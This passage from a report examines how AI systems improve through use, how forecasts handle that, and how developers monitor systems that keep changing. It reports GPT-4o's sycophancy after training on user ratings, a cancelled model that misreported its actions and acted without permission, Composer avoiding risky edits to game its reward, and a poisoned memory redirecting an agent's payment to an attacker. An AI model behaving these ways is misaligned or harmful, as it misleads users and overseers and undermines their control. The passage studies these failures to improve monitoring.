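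To show how fast the final phase could be, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. That would produce 4,000 person-months of experience per job, or 333 years, which Forethought rounds to 300. At about 1,900 working hours a year, this is roughly 640,000 hours, or eight 40-year careers. The scheme is affordable for many jobs, but covering 1,000 occupations would require a million participants.

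However, no recording would be longer than four months, so none would show a year-long project from start to finish. A model that learns inefficiently would also gain little from the recordings. Patel roughly estimates that models in training are a millionth as sample efficient as people. At that rate, a model would learn from 640,000 hours what a person learns in about 40 minutes. The estimate is too harsh for a model that already knows a lot, but it shows why Forethought needs the better learning algorithm to come first.

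Recording people who work without AI doesn't count as deployment, because no model is doing the work. So in Forethought's scenario, research produces the learner, and planned collection may supply much of the data it needs for specific jobs. Deployment would matter most for knowledge specific to one role, which an AI would have to learn by shadowing the person in that role.

Firms may also refuse to share their data, as many do now. Forethought expects AI companies to offer these firms more than their expected future profits, perhaps in shares, because the data would be worth more when used across the whole economy. It is more convinced by an arrangement in which a firm gets its own version of the model, trained on its data, that nobody else can use. Firms might still distrust the AI company, employees might resist being replaced, and some owners might hold out for a higher price. Forethought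 thinks that once one firm in an industry accepted, competition would make it hard for the others to keep refusing. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

Private versions would protect firms' secrets but slow learning, since no model would see every firm's work. They would also rule out much of the pooling that Patel hopes for. Public hospitals and tax offices may have some of the data that is hardest to replace, but they face little pressure from competition.

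Forethought acknowledges that the need for data could delay the first phase, because models still generalise poorly from RL and AI research involves many different tasks. It also expects slowdowns later, because AI will learn today's methods from millions of human explanations, but nobody will have written about the methods that AI invents. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It worries more about computing power, since some algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs. If many advances are like this, a shortage of chips could prevent progress from accelerating at all.

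### Doubts about learning in isolation

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, agrees with Forethought that AI will speed up research before it can learn flexibly on the job. In another comment on the 2025 essay, he gives flexible online learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expects AI coders to accelerate the research that produces it. Greenblatt also expects fully automated AI research before AI can match the best humans' sample efficiency. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computation, one such run could already make it vastly superhuman. He concludes that human-like learning will probably arrive late or require far more computation than a brain uses.

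Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn will discover an algorithm that people have sought for decades. He adds that AI labs don't act as if they expect this, because they pay to teach models skills that an automated researcher doesn't need, such as making slides. But a lab can fund research by selling models that make slides, so this spending is weak evidence of what its leaders expect.

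*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Forethought's picture. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI improving itself in a data centre would get better at tests while making much less progress at the work the tests represent. The code's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a software benchmark.

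Reed argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, because the relevant data doesn't exist for most tasks. The internet contains a lot of advice about negotiating but few complete records of negotiations. Training on that advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Some information can't exist in advance. For example, customers reveal what they want only when somebody offers it to them. For the same reason, Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could choose the best learning algorithm without a varied supply of real problems.

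Forethought's recordings would partly meet this objection. People negotiate every day, and a camera could capture how they do it. Recordings couldn't show how customers would respond to a product that nobody has sold, but human workers don't know that either. An AI that learned as fast as a person would need some contact with customers, but not necessarily years of it, and its copies could run many trials at once. Reed's argument is strongest where trials must happen in sequence, as with elections or drugs that take years to show their effects.

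Reed also suggests that AI companies may enter industries themselves to get the data. That would get around firms that refuse to share, but it would be slow and expensive. The resulting gains would clearly come from deployment.

### What laboratories have released

Predictions at the start of 2026 were optimistic. Transformer's January article *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as expecting continual learning to get "solved in a satisfying way" that year. Amodei had said it might be easier than it seemed. Google already let business customers adapt Gemini with small sets of additional weights, a method called LoRA. This changes what the model does for one customer, but someone has to prepare the data and start the training, so the model isn't learning as it works.

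Google's researchers had also proposed new designs. Titans adds a small memory network that updates when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning has layers that change at different speeds, so that it can learn new information quickly without erasing older knowledge. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this was not a breakthrough and probably only made the model forget a little less. The tests didn't show whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings.

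Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework* presented a "sleep" phase that consolidates new knowledge in a model's weights, but it still described deployed language models as largely static. The underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), lists many recent projects on self-distillation, including one that repeatedly collects experience from deployment and trains the model on it. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra included a more modest experimental feature in its coding agent Codex, which finds earlier messages and test results even if the agent made no note of them. This feature improves the model's context without changing its weights.

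As of December 2026, no leading laboratory has announced a general model that updates its weights from each customer's work. Cursor remains the main commercial example of frequent updating, but its models learn from all users together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that existing research could bring weight-level learning sooner than people assume. Companies have reasons to delay it even if it works, including customers' privacy and the risk, described in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, that new learning will overwrite safety training.

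### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides expect continual learning to be "solved", so a laboratory's announcement that it had done so would reveal little by itself. Where the learning method came from, how much data it needed and whether what a system learned from one customer helped another would matter more.

| Observation | Would favour Patel and Reed | Would favour Forethought or Lambert |
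|---|---|---|
| A developer trains one copy of a model on months of real work and gives another equal training in simulators | The first does much better, even in jobs that neither has done | The two do about equally well, or the first is better only at the jobs it practised |
| An agent starts an unfamiliar job that lasts for months | It stops improving until its weights change | It keeps improving with context and saved notes (Lambert) |
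| A laboratory tries a learning method from digital tasks on physical or commercial work | The method needs far more examples than a person does | The method needs about as many as a person, or fewer (Forethought) |
| AI takes over most AI research | Test scores rise quickly, but performance in other occupations follows only after wide use | Sample efficiency rises sharply before wide use (Forethought) |
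| Firms negotiate over their data | Many allow shared training, and each new industry improves the model for the others | Most accept only private versions, and these still learn quickly (Forethought) |

The most informative experiment would compare a copy of a model trained on real work with a copy trained in simulators, and a large developer could run it now. The developer would have to give both copies the same amount of training and test them on jobs outside the training data, because a model trained for months on one company's software will do better with that software.

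## Forecasting when use adds to progress

Most forecasts of AI capability don't include use as an input, so they don't estimate how much it adds to progress. Forecasters extend a trend in test results, or calculate progress from computing power and research labour. If use contributed to past progress, its contribution is already in the trend, and forecasters who extend the trend assume that this contribution will keep growing as before. That assumption fails if adoption slows, or if a much better model attracts many more users.

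### Where use enters current forecasts

The simplest method is to plot results against the date and extend the line. Forecasters often do this with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. The date is the only input, so it stands in for everything that changed over the period, including the number of users. This is why Wright's law and a time trend fit the same data equally well.

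Testers usually run a model around the time of its release, with software they supply, so a trend in test results also leaves out the memories and tools that customers add later.

Other forecasts model the research itself. The best known is the AI Futures Model, built by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces these to eight, and its central equation is short enough to check for a deployment term:

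S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further progress gets harder.

Customers affect the equation's inputs, although it has no term for them. METR assumes that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and customers will have to pay for much of that growth. It also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. That figure includes any gains from users' data, which the model attributes to research.

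This hidden part could be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers measure as software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. But in the experiments described earlier, most of the better data came from improved filtering of web pages, so only some of this progress, and perhaps very little, would come from deployment.

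The equation does include a term, f, for use by a developer's own staff. If AI can do half the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour on each. With α at 0.25, this speeds up progress by about 19%. But f depends only on how capable the AI is, so the equation includes the labour AI saves but not what researchers learn about a model's faults by working with it.

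| Forecast | Customers' data | Customers' money | Staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | Hidden in the trend | Hidden in the trend | Hidden in the trend |
| METR's simple model | Hidden in the starting pace | Hidden in assumed growth of computing power | Explicit, as saved labour |
| AI Futures Model | Hidden: data improves in step with algorithms | Hidden in assumed growth of computing power | Explicit, as saved labour |
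| Epoch AI's GATE | No separate term | Explicit, through the wider economy | Explicit, as saved labour |

METR points out that, of the three models, only GATE tracks how AI's effects on the broader economy feed back into AI progress.

Leaving out deployment is probably not the largest source of error in these forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Accounting for deployment matters most when a forecaster trusts a trend because it has held for several years, since use grew unusually fast in those years.

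### When adoption slows

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a system's performance follows Wright's law, with cumulative use X in place of cumulative production:

performance = A × X^0.2

Nobody has measured this exponent for AI, and 0.2 is only an illustration. With that value, a tenfold increase in cumulative use over a year multiplies performance by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, and a doubling multiplies it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

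If a forecaster has watched use grow tenfold a year and treats the 58% annual improvement as a time trend, they will predict a tenfold improvement over the next five years. But if cumulative use only doubles each year, performance will only double over that period, and the forecast will be five times too high. Adding steady progress from research doesn't change this ratio. If research also multiplies performance by 1.5 each year, the forecast improvement is about 76-fold and the actual improvement is about 15-fold.

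Growth in cumulative use can also slow suddenly. After years of tenfold growth, the latest year accounts for about 90% of cumulative use. If annual use then stays level, cumulative use grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The yearly improvement in performance falls from 58% to 14%, then 8%, then 6%.

### When better systems attract more use

To avoid this mistake, the forecaster could assume that use will follow a fixed adoption curve and level off. That risks the opposite error, because people use better systems more.

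Suppose that use rises with the square of performance, and that researchers find a way to double performance. Use quadruples. Once cumulative use is also four times what it would have been, it improves performance by a further factor of 4^0.2, or 1.32. That attracts more use, which brings another, smaller improvement, and performance eventually settles at about 3.2 times its original path. A forecaster who had held use to its fixed curve would have predicted only a doubling.

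Whether such a loop fades or accelerates depends on two exponents. Let performance grow as X^b, and let the rate of new use grow as performance to the power e. New use then grows as X^(b × e), which gives three cases:

- If b × e is less than 1, new use grows more slowly than the use already accumulated. Without help from research, the percentage improvement gets smaller every year.
- If b × e equals 1, the percentage improvement stays constant.
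- If b × e is greater than 1, the percentage improvement gets larger every year.

In the example, b × e is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the loop amplifies what research achieves but can't sustain growth by itself. To sustain growth, e would have to be at least 5, so doubling performance would have to multiply use by 32. That might happen when a model first becomes good enough for a new kind of work. It seems much less likely once most people who could benefit are already customers, although agents that work around the clock could raise use without new customers.

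The condition has a practical advantage because the product b × e doesn't depend on the scale used to measure performance. Benchmark scores have no natural scale, so the value of b depends on the one chosen, but any change of scale that raises b lowers e in proportion.

Forecasters apply the same test to AI that does AI research. The test depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that the probability of acceleration is about 60%.

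The invented use loop, at 0.4, is only as strong as the bottom of that range. But if both loops run at once and are measured on the same scale, their strengths add. A research loop with r = 0.7 and a use loop at 0.4 would each fade alone, but together they come to 1.1, which is enough for progress to accelerate. Leaving out use could therefore change whether a forecast shows acceleration when the research loop's r is slightly below 1. At Forethought's median, research would accelerate even without use.

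### Steps at releases or progress between them

Benchmark charts show progress as a step at each release, partly because that is when people run the tests. Suppose a customer's system scores 50 when she installs it, and a memory of past tasks raises this to 56 over the next six months. A new model then scores 60 without the memory and 64 with it. The chart shows a step from 50 to 60, but the customer saw a gradual rise from 50 to 56 and then a step to 64.

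A forecast of when AI will reach a score of 55 would be wrong for someone whose system reached it before the new model came out. Forecasters can deal with this by stating whether a question is about a model on release day or a system in use.

How smooth progress looks also depends on how use leads to improvement. Memories and shared skills improve a system between releases. Training on users' responses improves it at the next update, which may be hours or months away. Gains from use by a developer's own staff build up out of public view and reach outsiders all at once.

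Frequent releases also make the steps smaller. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists new Claude models in September, October and November 2026. With releases this close together, a trend line is a fair approximation for most purposes, except for the effects of a customer's own memory.

### Whether a leader's users widen its lead

A company with more users gains more from use, but its lead widens only if its cumulative use grows by a larger percentage than its rival's. If the leader has ten times as much cumulative use and the exponent is 0.2, its system is 58% better. If both companies' cumulative use then doubles every year, the leader stays 58% ahead.

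If new users respond to performance as in the earlier example, a system that is 58% better attracts 1.58², or 2.5, times as much new use. That is far less than the leader's existing tenfold advantage, so the lead shrinks. It widens only if b × e is greater than 1, the same condition as before.

But e can be much higher here, because when two companies compete, the better one can take its rival's customers even if total use stays the same. A programmer who can switch models from a menu has little reason to keep using the second best. If e were 6, the leader would attract 16 times as much new use and pull further ahead. Long contracts, habit and saved memories tie customers to the product they already use, which lowers e but also protects the leader.

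The evidence so far doesn't suggest that users' data creates a growing lead. Access to Google's data would have improved Bing's click-through rate by only about 6%, and American AI companies with very different numbers of users have stayed close in capability. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that these American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

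Some of this closeness may come from copying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If so, the followers had been getting part of the benefit of customers' use of the leaders' models. Staff use seems more likely than customer use to widen a lead, because a rival can't easily copy the help that an unreleased model gives its developer's researchers.

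### What a pause in training stops

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to stay safe. Amodei also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

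Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, along with the delay, Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Rojas adds that the company has limited internal use of one frontier model until it has done more tests. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

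A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its model shows the six-week delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the gap between companies, and a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Both can be right, because a delay can matter a great deal to a company's lead and very little to when dangerous capabilities first arrive.

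The waiting period has a larger effect in the forecasting model because it restricts staff use of every new frontier AI model. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Using the same group's latest forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay isn't longer because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

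These estimates include AI's help with research but not what customers contribute, most of which the delay leaves in place:

| Source of gains | What happens during the delay |
|---|---|
| Records of customers' work | Keep building up, because current models stay in service |
| Training on those records | Can continue for existing models, but not for the delayed one |
| Text and code that users publish | Keeps appearing, and a January run could include six more weeks of it |
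| Memories, skills and tools | Keep improving |
| Customers' money | Keeps coming in from current models |
| Staff use | Continues with current models, with limits on some new ones |

With the invented exponent of 0.2, six weeks of use would improve performance by about 5% if cumulative use is growing tenfold a year, and by under 2% if it is doubling each year. A company could get only part of this improvement without training a new model. It could get the rest later by training on the records, which would still be available in January.

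The pause in releases probably reduces Anthropic's deployment gains from customers more than the pretraining delay does. On-policy training needs responses to the current model, which customers can't give without access to it. Customers would also have found faults in the model that older ones don't share.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but if so, the delay prevented even less research than it appears to have, and records of use are most valuable in post-training. To stop capability from growing, a government would have to restrict much more than large training runs, including updates to existing models and developers' use of their own models.

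### The data a forecaster would need

Three kinds of records would let forecasters replace the invented exponents with measured ones. The first is monthly test results from frozen checkpoints. A developer would keep a copy of each model's weights and test it every month, once with its original tools and once with the memories, skills and tools that customers currently use. The difference between the two scores shows how much people have improved the system without changing the model, although some of that improvement will come from planned engineering. The score with the original tools should stay the same unless the test itself changes, perhaps because a website that the model has to use now works differently.

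The second is the volume of use, separated by model version and by type of work. The type of work matters because a model can learn much more from some kinds than from others. Customer use and staff use also need separate totals, since a price rise or a waiting period affects them differently.

To estimate b, forecasters need changes in use that are unrelated to quality, such as those caused by a launch in a new country or a long outage. To estimate e, they need to know how much use rose when a better model replaced an older one at the same price.

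The third is the gain between versions, broken down by training stage. A developer could measure what training on records of use adds by testing each model just before and just after that stage, and comparing the gain with that of a control copy trained on other data.

Anthropic's delay is an opportunity to collect some of this evidence. Pretraining has stopped but customers are still using the products, so testing the same products in November and January would show how much they improved without a new base model. Continuing research would account for part of any improvement, but tests with frozen checkpoints could separate the effects of changes to the weights from those of changes to the rest of the product.

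## Monitoring systems that change with use

A test of a model's weights can show no change while the product customers use gets worse. This happened to Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. An update on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing things. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting how much the model could write between actions. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed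 or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff missed the problems partly because they were using different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away.

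A developer who wants to trace such a decline needs a record of everything that could have caused it:

| What can change | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An update makes a chatbot more flattering | The checkpoint behind each response |
| Stored memory | An agent saves a wrong payment address | The notes it read, and which version wrote them |
| Instructions and settings | A length limit makes code worse | The full instructions and the reasoning level |
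| Tools | A website redesigns its checkout | The tool's version and what it returned |
| Users | More people ask for personal advice | The mix of tasks over time |

Memory is especially hard to inspect. In the experiments of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories changed how agents used their tools in every model, and a small share of biased memories could have nearly the full effect. Reading the memories may not reveal which one is harmful. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads five memories before booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. To find the harmful memory, an engineer has to neutralise each one in turn and replay the rest of the task, which is too slow while a customer waits. Pan and colleagues therefore run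 the replays in advance and train a second model to predict the results.

### Separating the system from its tasks

Suppose that a customer-service agent completed 70% of its tasks in June and, after an update, 68% in September. The update may have made the agent worse, or customers may have started bringing it harder problems. To find out, the developer can run the old version on September's tasks and the new version on June's. The results might look like this:

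| | June's tasks | September's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 60% |
| New version | 76% | 68% |

The new version scores 6 points higher than the old one on June's tasks and 8 points higher on September's. September's tasks are harder, by 10 points for the old version and 8 for the new one. Averaged over both orders, as in the Shapley value, the update added 7 points and the change in tasks subtracted 9, for the observed fall of 2. The opposite error is also possible, because success can rise when customers stop giving the agent the work it fails at.

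To make this comparison, the developer has to keep the old version working, with its memory, instructions and tools, and save enough of each task to run it again. Even then, the new version may have an advantage on September's requests because users had already adapted to it.

A change in what people use a model for can matter even if its success rate stays the same. OpenAI noticed in spring 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A model's habit of agreeing with users does more harm when they ask for personal advice than when they ask for a recipe.

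### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not quantify each change's contribution.

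Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' impressions and released the model.

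The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

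OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B tests looked good. It made such a decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

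### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A trait can also spread from one version to the next without affecting any test score. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company then checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the word became much more common with GPT-5.4.

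The first clue came from usage records, which showed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI then examined the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

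OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit spread beyond it. As mentions rose during training with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also reused some of its models' outputs as examples in later training, which made the next models more likely to use the word. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

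In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it picked up the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit.

When Roe and colleagues trained models on unselected outputs from their predecessors, traits mostly persisted or faded. In OpenAI's case, a reward in the company's planned training kept selecting for the trait, so users did not cause the spread, though their complaints helped reveal it. The investigators were also lucky that the trait was a word they could count. A growing tendency to agree with users would have been much harder to find in the same records.

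### Comparing one version with the next

The basic tool for catching unwanted changes is a regression set, a fixed collection of requests that a developer runs on every version. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose a simple statistic to go with it:

D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action. Suppose two versions each answer 900 of 1,000 requests and pass the other 100 to a person. If the new version answers 40 requests that the old one passed to a person, and passes to a person 40 that the old one answered, D is 8% even though the totals are the same. A reviewer can then look at those 80 requests, some of which the new version may handle better.

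Language models behave somewhat randomly, so the developer should also run the old version twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 3% of them, only a difference above 3% between the old and new versions suggests a real change.

The statistic misses any change in what an answer says. Both versions of GPT-4o would have answered a user who asked for praise of a bad idea, so D could have been close to zero while the advice got worse. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers as well. They also recommend adding new requests from changed conditions, since a fixed set can't include tasks nobody had thought of when it was written.

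Outsiders can detect some changes too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model, for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year.

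Only 23% of the endpoints accessible through one large gateway reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests a later method, which needs only the text of the replies, on 131 endpoints. The method looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which one the model returns.

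Both methods can show that something has changed, but not what or why, and they can be triggered by new hardware as well as by new weights. They would also have missed the problems with Claude Code, because the API was working normally.

### Releasing gradually and rolling back

A developer can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a small group first, but the group may be too small to reveal the problem. If a system succeeds at 70% of its tasks, the developer needs about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests lowers the success rate by about 0.6 points, and detecting that takes over 100,000 tasks per version.

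*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault of about this size at Anthropic in August 2025. A routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Neither the company's evaluations nor its small test groups caught it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A routine change on 29 August then sent more traffic to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. The cause was infrastructure, but a bad lesson that affected equally few requests would be just as hard to notice. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic added gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that could make the model less capable.

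In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of checks on upgrades to a simulated robot arm's skills, such as grasping objects. The first checks blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty upgrades (75%) and accepted all 18 sound ones. Later checks included a sandbox and a shadow mode, in which the new version received live inputs but did not control the arm. Shadow mode caught 40% of the detected regressions, all of which the sandbox had missed. When an upgrade caused problems after activation, rollback restored a working state about 80% of the time.

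The 75% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. The first checks caught every upgrade with a clear fault, such as a demand for new permissions, but none of the six borderline ones, so a test with more borderline cases would have given a lower rate. In another experiment, the system stopped every faulty upgrade but apparently also refused over half of the sound ones. A language model's faults are likely to be less clear-cut than a robot skill's demand for new permissions, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the same checks would work on a chatbot.

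Rolling back a system that learns takes more than restoring old weights. Suppose a flattering model saves a note that a user's business plan is excellent. The note will remain after the developer restores the previous model. Deleting every note from that week would remove it, but might also remove the user's new address. If each note records which version wrote it, the developer can review only the notes that the flattering version wrote.

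Abbas and colleagues note that people can correct or delete a memory without retraining the model. They suggest keeping new information in memory first, and training it into the weights only once it has proved stable and the new version has passed regression tests. Training data may need cleaning as well. OpenAI found that the training examples for GPT-5.5 contained mentions of goblins that came from a personality it had retired.

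### What monitoring can miss

An alarm that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If the alarm goes off at a drop of one point and each weekly update lowers the score by 0.3 points, it will never sound, even though the score will fall about 16 points in a year. One of the faulty upgrades in Qin and colleagues' simulation raised the rate of anomalies by 0.04, just below the threshold of 0.05, though a later check caught it. Developers can reduce this problem by also comparing every version with a fixed reference from, say, a year ago. But the current version will differ from the reference in many ways that developers intended, so somebody has to sort the harmful changes from the rest.

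Privacy rules can make faults harder to diagnose. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often couldn't see the responses they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic asks users to report problems, but people are more likely to report broken code than advice that wrongly agrees with them.

Personal memories also make monitoring harder because each customer's copy of the system can develop differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody can fully retest a general system after everything it learns from every user, and that today's monitors suit the version released rather than what it later becomes. If a full test costs $100, testing a million copies costs $100 million each time. Testing a random sample of 1,000 copies costs $100,000 and will almost certainly include one with a fault that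 affects 1% of them. If the fault affects one copy in 100,000, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause or undo a copy's learning, and monitors that forecast its behaviour.

The hardest changes to catch are those that improve the numbers a developer is watching. Besides the reward, Cursor's engineers tracked how often Composer edited code, which is how they discovered that it was avoiding risky edits. Measures outside the reward are therefore valuable, but less so once the developer uses them to choose which version to release. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, a developer who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. The developer can guard against this by retesting the chosen version on tasks that were not used to choose it.

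## Evaluating a system before release when it will keep improving

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers or automate AI research. The results describe one checkpoint, with the tools and settings the testers gave it. If the system later learns from its users, the results describe an earlier version of it.

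Testers try to account for capabilities that people will find in the model after release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists six assumptions that connect a result in a test environment to a claim about deployment: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Continued learning weakens coverage and transfer the most, because testers can't try tasks that customers haven't thought of yet, and the system will have changed by the time customers bring them.

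Thorough testing is also much slower than the fastest updates. METR took eleven weeks to assess how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. If Cursor released a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, it would release about 370 in that time. METR's investigation was broader than a test of one dangerous skill, but other thorough tests also depend on people. OpenAI's "deep dives", for example, can include studies in biology laboratories and experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Automated tests can keep pace with frequent updates, but they measure proxies for a dangerous capability, such as how well a model answers questions about laboratory work.

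### Whether learning after release voids the result

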